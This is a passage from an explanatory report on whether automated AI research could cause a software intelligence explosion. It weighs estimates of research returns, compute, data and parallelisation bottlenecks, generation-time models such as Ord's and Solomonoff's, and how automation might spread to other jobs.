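### Progress that depended on more chips

A more serious problem with the historical estimates is that AI companies were rapidly buying more chips while their software improved, so some of what looks like better software may have come from the extra chips.

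A 2024 study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain this gain by training small networks with and without the main inventions of the period. A modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network it replaced. Including published estimates for improvements they didn't test, such as better data, raised the total gain to about 76 times.

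The rest of the gain seems to depend on scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 times at a low standard of performance to 29 times at a higher one. If the trend continued up to 2023 levels of compute, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers would account for a factor of 352. Dividing compute better between network size and training data contributes another factor of 3.7. The remaining inventions multiply the gain by only 2.6, for a combined gain of about 3,360.

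Much of the measured progress therefore came from running existing inventions on more chips. Gundlach and colleagues show how misleading such measurements can be by comparing a series of ever larger transformers, all of the same improved design, with two older designs. The improved transformers' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63 per cent a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

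In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips would stay roughly fixed, so this kind of progress would stop. Tadepalli converts the 2.6-fold gain into a growth rate of 0.09 a year, compared with 0.86 for the number of researchers. If that gain were all the progress possible on fixed chips, r would be about 0.1.

That is probably much too low, because the chips would be fixed at today's enormous scale. By the same estimates, a company still using LSTMs in 2023 could have become hundreds of times more efficient by switching to transformers, without buying more chips. AI researchers might make discoveries like that too, if any remain. One reason for doubt, according to Forethought, is that each increase in computing power may have opened up a new set of easy discoveries. With fixed chips, researchers would have to keep searching the same set.

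The factor of 352 is also uncertain, since Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated it from networks with at most 29 million parameters, tiny by commercial standards. Their study stops in 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length. Still, the study gives good reason to think the historical estimates of r are too high for a world with fixed chips, though nobody can say by how much.

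### Counting researchers

Estimates of research effort are also unreliable. A count of papers on language models leaves out work in other fields that contributed ideas. Transformers, for example, rely on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, and this technique owes much to computer vision research.

Leaving some researchers out of the count doesn't bias the estimate of r if their numbers grew at the same rate as everyone else's. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research grew more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, an estimate that uses only company data overstates the growth in effort and therefore underestimates r.

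They also tried measuring OpenAI's inputs directly, by combining growth in its staff with growth in its compute spending. Their figures imply an r of about 0.96, roughly half of what they got for language models by counting papers. The choice of proxy can therefore determine whether r is above or below 1.

Tadepalli finds even wider disagreement about software, with estimates of efficiency growth that differ by a factor of ten. Better data on this would resolve 45 per cent of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's model about whether an explosion occurs, more than better data on everything else combined.

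### More researchers or better ones

The formula treats a better AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of the old ones, which Chan and colleagues admit is questionable. If a company makes its models cheaper to run, it really can run more of them. But if it uses more efficient training to build a more capable model, someone has to estimate how many old models the new one is worth, and there is little data on that.

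Tadepalli points out that, taken literally, the formula implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ho and Whitfill similarly say that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would probably have little effect on the world. Ord therefore says that the formula describes a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion.

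This may mean that the usual estimates of r are too low. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, more capable models would add more to research than the formula implies. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably do so whenever that helped more. But Ho and Whitfill note that if A measured intelligence, its past growth would probably look much slower, which would lower r.

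Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, such as fine-tuning and better tools. Forethought reports that a single improvement of this kind can often do as much in a particular area as five times the training compute. It suggests that such improvements could double r, and that gains in capability could double it again. Its best guess for r is between 1 and 4, which it lowers to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed supply of chips for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got conflicting results on this constraint from two versions of their model. Forethought's adjustments are judged rather than measured, and they are large enough to determine whether r is above or below 1.

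Tadepalli instead treats efficiency and capability as separate requirements, both of which must improve fast enough. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of compute on tasks it has already mastered, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, while improving capability alone spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

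Tadepalli measures capability using METR's time horizons and the lengths of METR's test tasks. Each time the horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60 per cent of the work that only humans could do before. On this basis, capability has a return of 3.45, well above the required 1, though the interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency has a return of only 1.07. Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times, drawing each input from its plausible range, and both requirements held in 49 per cent of the runs. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

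Tadepalli warns against reading 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion. The model also treats an AI's ability to choose research directions better than any human as only a gain in efficiency, so it could miss an explosion driven by that ability.

A value of r only slightly above 1 would make little practical difference. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. If r is 1.07, each doubling takes about 4 per cent less time than the last, and if r is 0.96, about 3 per cent more. The two would be hard to tell apart for the first few years. Even at 1.07, the pace would take more than seven years to rise tenfold. By then software quality would have doubled about 50 times, a more than quadrillionfold gain on the same chips, and physical limits might well have stopped progress long before. Compounding alone would produce a sudden explosion from today's pace only if r were well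 above 1. At values close to 1, the speed of progress would depend much more on the initial jump in labour than on compounding.

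## What could hold the loop back

The calculations of r treat labour as the only input to AI research. Research also needs chips for experiments, data to train on and, for now, people. Some steps have to happen in order, however many researchers there are. If any of these failed to keep up with a fast-growing automated workforce, progress could level off even with r above 1.

### Chips for experiments

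AI companies use most of their research compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on the final training of released models, and the rest on training whose results never went directly into a product.

Automating research would add researchers without adding chips. If a company with 2,000 researchers added 2 million AI ones, each researcher would have about a thousandth as much compute for experiments. The AI researchers would also need chips to run on. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the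 shortage of compute one of the strongest objections to such an explosion.

How much it matters depends on whether labour can replace compute. A researcher with more time might design one careful experiment instead of ten rough ones, but at some point somebody has to train a model to find out whether the idea works. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its compute per researcher by σ per cent. The usual formula for total research effort, F, is

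F = (γK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − γ)L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is compute for experiments, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. Suppose the weights are equal, K and L both start at 1, and only labour grows.

| σ | Research effort when labour grows 100-fold | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

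Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, the condition for explosive growth is the usual one, r above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be higher, above 2 when the weights are equal. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress could explode only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. They find this implausible because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

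Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Their first model gives a σ of 2.58, which means that labour and compute can easily replace each other.

Their second model accounts for the growth of AI models. It assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training run, so the cost of each experiment rises as that run grows. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. Yet wages fell as a share of spending, which suggests that the companies couldn't save on experiments by hiring more people. The estimate of σ in this model is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in theory, but this one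 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. The number of full-size experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that number changed in reality. The first estimate is less stable than they suggest. When they calculate compute prices differently, it drops to 0.89, which is below the dividing line of 1 but too close to distinguish from it. A more basic problem is that if the first model were right, allowing for the size of training runs should have left the estimate about the same. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and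 Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

The best reply to the compute objection is that useful experiments may not have to get bigger. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs in some cases, and more research might improve these predictions. If AI researchers learned to predict a full-size result from a run a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. But a single improvement would raise the limit on experiments only once, so the predictions would have to keep getting better for progress to keep accelerating. More efficient algorithms don't solve the problem by themselves, because the company would use them in its largest training runs too, and a full-size test would still take as many chips.

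*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes the extreme assumption that algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments. In that model, automating every researcher would not speed up progress. The assumption is a deliberate simplification, and it is hard to reconcile with how much AI companies pay their researchers.

A shortage of chips might also limit how useful new ideas are. Gundlach and colleagues found that many past inventions helped mainly in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues reply that companies may have found such inventions because they were buying more chips and had little reason to look for other kinds. With a fixed stock of chips, automated researchers could search for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent, but nobody knows how many such algorithms there are to find.

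### Work that stays at human speed

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and machines can take over 90 per cent of the work. If the machines do their part ten times as fast as people, the project takes 19 days. If they do it 100 times as fast, it takes 10.9 days. Even if they need no time, the human part still takes ten days, so the project can speed up at most tenfold.

In general, if machines do a fraction *f* of the work *S* times as fast, then

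speedup = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*S*)

which can never exceed 1/(1 − *f*). This is Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and originally described programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If AI does 40 per cent of the work 90 times as fast, science as a whole speeds up by only about 65 per cent.

The limit moves as automation spreads.

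| Share of work at human speed | Speedup if machines are 100 times as fast | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 25% | 3.9 | 4 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 50.3 | 100 |
| 0% | 100 | No limit |

Most of the gain from automating AI research comes when the last tasks are automated. Automating the first half of the work at most doubles the speed of research, while automating the last 1 per cent also doubles it if the machines are 100 times as fast as people. A company could therefore automate research steadily for years with modest results and then speed up sharply.

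Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. If the rest of the work had stayed at human speed, research and development as a whole could have become at most about 1.35 times as fast, but AI also helps people with the rest.

The human share might shrink quickly. If each doubling of the time horizon kept removing 60 per cent of it, as in Tadepalli's model, a human share of 10 per cent would fall to 4 per cent after one doubling and 1.6 per cent after two. The maximum speedup would rise from 10 times to 25 times and then to about 63 times, which would take eight months if the horizon doubled every four. However, time horizons come mostly from tasks with clear answers, and the last few per cent of research work may consist largely of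 the judgement that models still lack. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks, but they note that there is no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the company keeps doing the same project. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) mentions a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, which is that people with faster computers often take on bigger problems instead of finishing sooner. A company could keep the project at 100 days, with the same ten days of human work, and get 9,000 days' worth of machine work out of the other 90. This helps if the extra machine work can make up for scarce human judgement, for example by testing a hundred ideas where an experienced researcher would pick the best three. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence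 in Research and Development*, accordingly treats the strength of the bottlenecks separately from the share of tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them.

In a tabletop exercise at METR, Kwa (2026) had three colleagues pretend for two simulated days that they had AI with a time horizon of about 200 hours, roughly 17 times that of the best models at the time. Most participants guessed that they got three to five times as much done. Kwa then sketched a future project that would take about 42 days, with AI agents working for only about eight hours. The rest of the time would go to long experiments, internal reviews, human contractors checking results, and waiting for an AI company to provide a model and approve the findings.

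One participant suggested that agents could reduce these delays by predicting reviewers' objections, so that researchers could address them before asking for comments. Researchers could also run several projects at once. The exercise is weak evidence, since it relied on a few people who evaluate AI systems rather than build them, guessing how they would use imaginary AI. Still, most of the delays in Kwa's sketch come from waiting, which smarter agents would not automatically shorten.

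### Problems that have to be solved in order

Full automation would remove the limit set by human work, but some research steps would still depend on earlier ones. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find a possible improvement, build it and test it, probably several times over. In AI research, each step of a training run starts from the parameters the previous step produced, and researchers often choose the next experiment after seeing the result of the last.

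The standard model doesn't limit how many researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, adds a cap that depends on "parallelization technology", meaning anything that helps divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. An accurate simulator would let engineers test many changes to a factory at the same time, and better software for managing teams of AI agents would let more of them work on the same project.

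Suppose a company can run 10 million AI researchers but can keep only 100,000 of them from duplicating one another's work. Adding another 10 million would achieve nothing, and progress depends on how fast the 100,000 cap rises. If the cap rises at least as fast as the workforce, the standard results hold. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology improves, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one.

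Having enough chips to try everything at once is not a realistic way round this. Trammell considers a model with 10 trillion parameters, each of which can only be 0 or 1. Just storing every possible version with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) makes a related argument about the models themselves. It holds that progress on problems such as reasoning and predicting how a system changes over time needs more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation. A company with twice as many chips can run twice as many sequences at once, but it needs faster chips or a better method to finish any one of them sooner.

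Trammell also gives several reasons why AI researchers might be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the existing ones know, and they can share code and experimental records without years of training. This could raise the cap a great deal, but only once. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, though. AI researchers could also become more intelligent, which would speed up research without adding to their number.

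According to Trammell, hardly anyone has studied how quickly the cap could rise. Researchers could test this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem and the same amount of time. Trammell suggests the NanoGPT challenge, in which people compete to speed up the training of a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment on that challenge that comes fairly close to this test. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labour, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speedup, fell much more slowly. But the agents' results came from a single run, and they may have levelled off because the remaining improvements were too hard for the agents, not because the work was hard to divide among them.

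### Data and feedback

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that outperform them. Genewein and colleagues also list a shortage of suitable training data among the things that could stop companies from scaling up their models.

Companies increasingly use synthetic data, which AI systems generate. A common worry is model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output lose rare facts and styles and accumulate small mistakes. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, part of a course on training methods, calls this worry outdated because collapse mainly affects a single model trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered output. Developers can avoid collapse by mixing in human data, using several models as teachers, removing duplicates and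 filtering out poor examples.

Filtering, however, requires a way to recognise poor examples. A computer can do this in mathematics and programming, but not for essays or research plans. For those tasks, the obstacle becomes a lack of reliable feedback rather than a lack of data, because a model that judges its own work may reward its own mistakes.

Agents that do AI research can quickly test whether a change makes a model learn faster, but it's harder to tell whether the model is becoming more intelligent in general. According to Genewein and colleagues, measuring such progress beyond the human level with any finite set of tests is an unsolved problem. The loop could therefore keep improving models' coding and mathematics without improving their research judgement.

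Cunningham and colleagues set out two opposing views of how much data matters. One is that most algorithmic improvements get more out of the same data, so a shortage need not stop progress. The other is that most apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data. Even if the second view is right, the outlook depends on the kind of data. Better filtering of internet text is probably a one-time gain, but AI systems might help design an ever larger supply of practice tasks.

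### Lossy self-improvement

In the March 2026 essay *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert combines several of these obstacles into an argument that friction will grow as AI systems become more complex. Lambert accepts that AI is already improving AI, but argues that a larger share of the work is wasted or repeated as a company puts more agents and compute into a problem. Lambert therefore expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

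Part of the argument is the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. A leading AI model has many parts that have to work together, and the best researchers improve many things at once, while agents are good at improving a single number, such as the error on a test. Lambert estimates that in the later stages of training, over 90 per cent of the difficulty lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else.

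Cunningham and colleagues show how narrow automation could produce a "growth spurt" that then fades. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute for that stage to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before. Progress would be rapid for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other stage.

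Lambert also doubts that companies can make good use of very large numbers of agents. A researcher may gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people get more out of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could come up with 300 to 400 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI systems that direct other agents to have the same problem soon. Company politics adds a smaller delay, because human leaders will still decide who gets chips worth billions of dollars.

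Supporters of the loop can answer that the estimates of r already include much of this friction. If complex systems are harder to improve, ideas get harder to find, which raises β and lowers r. Adding complexity as a further obstacle would count the same difficulty twice, unless friction is about to grow faster than it did in the past. It might, since no company has ever tried to coordinate millions of researchers. A reader commenting on Lambert's essay also replies that better models will create better synthetic data, which would offset the growing complexity. That is most plausible in fields where a computer can check the data.

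METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so friction had not cancelled out the gains by the autumn of 2026. This does not contradict Lambert, who expected a huge step in 2026 and thought that AI would take over engineering and much routine model research. Lambert has doubts about what comes next, because today's agents are good at refining known methods, but an accelerating loop may need them to invent new ones, as people did when they developed reasoning models.

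### Which obstacles have the best evidence

The limit set by human work has the strongest support. The arithmetic behind it is certain, and Anthropic's figures show that people were still closely involved in most of its research in August 2026. There is much less evidence about how long this will last.

The data shortage comes second among the possible limits. The projection for internet text is fairly specific, and models do much better in fields where a computer can check the answers, but there is less reason to think that a lack of data would hold back AI research in particular.

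Compute for experiments ranks third. Researchers have at least estimated the crucial quantity, but one estimate implies a severe bottleneck and the other implies none. Limits on parallel work rank fourth because some limit must exist, but nobody has measured it. Lambert's growing friction has the weakest support as a separate obstacle. The examples are realistic, but nobody has measured it separately from diminishing returns or the limits on parallel work.

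These obstacles are not listed in order of how much they could hold the loop back. Full automation would by definition remove the need for human work, but chips would still be scarce and some steps would still have to be done in order. If σ is close to zero, a software intelligence explosion is unlikely however high r is. As an easy way to learn more, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies ask their research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

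## How quickly the loop can turn

Even a company with plenty of chips and data needs time to find an improvement, build it into a new AI system, test that system and use it to speed up research. The standard formula leaves out this delay. In the earlier example with r at 1.39, software quality would reach infinity after about 19 months if each doubling kept taking less time than the last.

Ord accounts for generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one AI system to the improved system that replaces it in the research. He argues that most models neglect it, although it determines what kind of intelligence explosion is possible.

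### Three kinds of growth

Suppose an AI system starts with a capability of 2 on some scale and improves by one of three rules.

| Rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability doubles every year | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Capability is squared every year | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |
| Each generation adds 2 and takes half as long as the last, starting at two years | 2 | 4 | 6 | No limit |

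The first rule gives exponential growth, in which capability rises by the same factor every year. The second gives faster-than-exponential growth, because the factor itself rises, from 2 to 4 to 16 to 256. Capability gets very large but never becomes infinite.

The third rule gives singular growth, which in the mathematical model reaches infinity at a finite date. The generations take two years, one year, six months and so on. Each takes half the time left before the end of year 4, so infinitely many fit into four years. Each adds only 2 to capability, so the singularity comes entirely from the shrinking generation time. A day before the end of year 4, capability has reached just 22.

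In the standard formula, growth faster than exponential always reaches infinity at a finite date. The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised by how easily this happens. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) imagined computers adding to the world's knowledge, which leads to more computing power. If computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. If the number of computers and the power of each computer each rise in proportion to knowledge, total power rises with the square of knowledge, and knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date.

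Moravec later looked for the border between the two. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the growth rate rises with the logarithm of capability, which goes up by a fixed amount each time capability doubles. The result is faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity, but squaring the logarithm produces one. So in continuous models, only a narrow range of rules gives growth like that in the second row of the table. Ord shows that such growth becomes the normal case when improvements arrive in separate steps.

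### When growth can reach infinity

Ord's theorem says that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold.

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. Capability eventually passes every finite level.

If the generation times have no finite total, the system completes only finitely many generations before any given date. Each adds a finite amount of capability, so capability is still finite on that date. Capability also can't reach infinity if it never passes some level. But if the generation times have a finite total and capability has no upper limit, the system completes infinitely many generations by a certain date, and together these take capability past every level.

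Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Suppose the generations take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These times shrink towards zero but have no finite total, because the third and fourth together take more than half a year, as do the next four, the next eight, and each later group twice as large as the one before. About 12,000 generations fit into the first ten years, but no finite period is long enough for infinitely many. There is therefore no singularity, even if every generation multiplies capability by 2<sup>A</sup>, where A is the capability already reached, as in Ord's example.

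If the *n*th generation takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> years, only slightly less than 1/*n*, infinitely many generations take about 100 years in total. Capability grows without limit in that time even if the generations add only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, because those gains have no finite total.

Any lower limit on generation time, whether a year or a second, rules out singular growth. But *doubling* time can shrink even when such a limit exists. In the second row of the table, every generation takes a year, yet the fourth year contains eight doublings and the fifth contains 16. The doubling times calculated earlier from r are therefore not generation times.

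### Solomonoff's four years

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff produced an early model of an explosion driven by shorter generations. Ord gives a simplified version. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the researchers work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The total is

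2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

and the speed of computers reaches infinity at the end of year 4.

The original model, from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), is slower and depends on spending. It assumes that the cost of computing halves every four years, that it will halve every two years once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, and that society will keep buying more machines. If each year's budget could buy, at the starting price, as much research capacity as the whole human community had, the "infinity point" would come after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it would take 11 years, and with a hundredth of it, more than 21 years.

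Solomonoff predicted that the research community would grow at least 100-fold in the 11 years. He did not expect an actual infinity, and wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down.

The equations could break down if, for example, each generation takes some minimum time. Suppose that in Ord's version no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings happen on schedule, and computers are 16 times as fast after three years and nine months. From then on, every doubling takes three months, so speed doubles four times a year, a 16-fold increase. Computers are 32 times as fast as at the start by the end of year 4, rather than infinitely fast, and 512 times as fast a year later.

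That is still extremely fast, since the same progress would have taken eight years at the original pace. With a minimum generation time of one month, growth would settle at a factor of 4,096 a year. If each generation brought a larger multiple than the last, growth would stay faster than exponential despite the minimum. A lower limit on generation time prevents progress from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it makes progress manageable only if the limit is long and the gain per generation is modest.

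*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. It calculates a "reproduction number" by comparing how much a gain in AI's research ability raises later productivity with how much harder the next gain becomes. If the number is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. Extra researchers and chips speed up this growth, but however many a company adds, a small gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle. If the number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the gain can at most quadruple in a year. Going faster would require shorter cycles or stronger feedback.

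### How long a generation takes

AI development contains many loops, and their generation times differ enormously.

| What AI improves | Time per generation | Scope for shortening it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's instructions and tools | Seconds to hours | Already short |
| A model trained from scratch | Months | Considerable, down to an unknown minimum |
| Chips | Years | Some in design, less in manufacturing |
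| Chipmaking equipment | Decades | Least, because it requires physical development and construction |

The fastest loops are unlikely to produce much improvement on their own. Ord expects an agent that keeps rewriting its own instructions to run out of improvements soon if its underlying model never changes. AIDE², whose language models stayed the same, accepted only seven rewrites in eight days.

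Training from scratch matters more because it can produce a more capable model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that a company can use better algorithms to shorten training. If an algorithm halves the compute that training requires, the company can spend the usual three months training a better model, or six weeks training one as good as it would have had without the algorithm.

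Forethought estimates that, without retraining, software efficiency would have to double about five times before progress became twice as fast. Retraining raises this to six, because an AI company uses one doubling to halve the length of its training runs. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes about 20 per cent longer. The effect is larger in extreme scenarios. If one doubling would have been enough without retraining, the company needs two.

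This calculation assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as AI takes over research. If full automation arrived suddenly, while runs still took 100 days, the delay would be much longer. In one of Forethought's simulations, software reaches infinity after 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it. Starting with 30-day runs cuts the 16 months to 10. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs become shorter first, or AI improves greatly through changes that need no retraining, such as lower running costs and better tools.

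The simulations reach infinity because they let training become faster without limit. Ord doubts this is possible. Cutting a three-month run to one day through efficiency alone would use up between six and seven doublings, none of which would make the model more capable. A company would also have to spread the work over enough chips, which is hard because training steps have to happen in order. Still, researchers can keep improving the software while a model trains, so progress doesn't stop entirely during a three-month run.

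The slowest loops, in chips and chipmaking equipment, could matter a great deal in the long run but can hardly drive an explosion that takes a year or two.

### How an explosion could unfold and end

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through four phases.

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work, and generation times fall towards machine speed. The growth rate keeps rising, so growth is faster than exponential.
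3. Generation times reach their minimum. Growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
4. Room for improvement runs out, and capability levels off.

The third phase is exponential only if each generation multiplies capability by the same factor. Ord considers this assumption plausible but does not derive it from data. In the standard model, the assumption means r is exactly 1. With a higher r, growth would stay faster than exponential even with fixed generation times.

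Self-improvement could reach several ceilings. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose an unfair game, and could not predict every chaotic system. Available resources set a lower ceiling on intelligence, since the solar system has only one star and expanding beyond it would be slow. Silicon chips and neural networks may have limits far below what other hardware and algorithms could achieve. Training data could also run short, or the first system in the chain could have a flaw that its successors never overcome.

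An explosion could therefore end well short of perfect rationality, and two explosions that began with different systems could end at different levels. But the ceiling could be near or far. If capability rose a millionfold before levelling off, the existence of a ceiling would do little to reassure people living through the rise.

In Burtsev's model, progress gets harder as AI nears the limit of the current research approach, until the reproduction number falls below 1. A new kind of architecture or training method could then raise the limit and start another burst, so an explosion might consist of several bursts with slower periods between them.

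Whether a shortage of data would limit the loop is disputed. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that AI would have to produce better data itself once it surpasses people, but expects this to slow an explosion rather than stop it. One reason it gives is that reinforcement learning can already produce data of superhuman quality. This is less convincing for research judgement, because a computer can't check it.

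### What rising growth rates can show

If a measure of AI capability grows by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third, and so on, it will be about 310 times as large after a year. This pattern, which Ord uses as an example, never reaches infinity, though anyone using the standard formula might conclude from the rising growth rate that a singularity is coming.

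The opposite mistake is also possible, because in the table of three rules, the process heading for infinity has the lowest capability at the end of year 3. Whether growth is singular depends on the whole future course of the process, so measurements over a finite period cannot establish or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about what comes next. Ord still counts rising returns as some evidence for an explosion and falling returns as some evidence against one.

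How fast progress appears also depends on the measure. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating scale. But each fixed gain in points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor, so on a scale of odds the same progress is exponential. Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. A system that makes a mistake on one task in 100 completes about 100 tasks between mistakes, and if it stops making mistakes, that number becomes infinite. METR's time horizon is somewhat similar. An infinite horizon would mean that AI was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, not that it was infinitely intelligent.

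These cautions apply to METR's finding that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before. Cotra writes that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. The doubled pace could be the start of Ord's second phase or a one-off increase from better coding tools. Burtsev likewise argues that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that improvements are reinforcing one another. In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, the reproduction number never reaches 1, but AI feedback brings superintelligence forward from year 96 to year 74.

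Cotra's extrapolation could come true without a singularity, because superintelligence requires only a finite amount of progress. But if each generation takes three months, only four fit into a year, so AI would have to improve a great deal in each one or substantially between training runs. Outsiders can't tell how likely this is without knowing how long a generation takes inside the leading companies. Ord suggests requiring those companies to report their generation times, especially for the first stage of training and for later reinforcement learning.

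## Whether every other job would follow

The direct product of recursive self-improvement is better AI, however fast it happens. Unlike Good's ultraintelligent machine, an automated AI researcher might be good at little besides AI research, so the claim that every other job would follow needs an explanation of how the researcher, or the systems it builds, could replace a lawyer or a nurse.

### From AI research to other work

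Designing an AI for a new task is AI research. A developer decides what counts as doing the task well, collects examples or builds a simulation for the AI to practise in, trains a network, and fixes what goes wrong. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares to millions of researcher-years of laboratory work. If machines could do all the work of building such a system, a company could order one for any occupation and pay little more than the cost of the compute.

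Cheap research labour could also remove obstacles outside AI. If a job needs a better robot hand or a lighter battery, AI systems could work on that. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a strong version of this idea, in which automated AI engineers solve "all the remaining bottlenecks to fully automating everything". This version, like Aschenbrenner's version of the last-job argument, requires only that AI research be automated first, though it includes the caveat that regulation could slow adoption in medicine and law.

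AlphaFold also shows that this argument leaves out the need for data. It learned from protein structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over several decades. Without those results, even a machine that designed the network very quickly would have had nothing to train it on.

### A century in a decade

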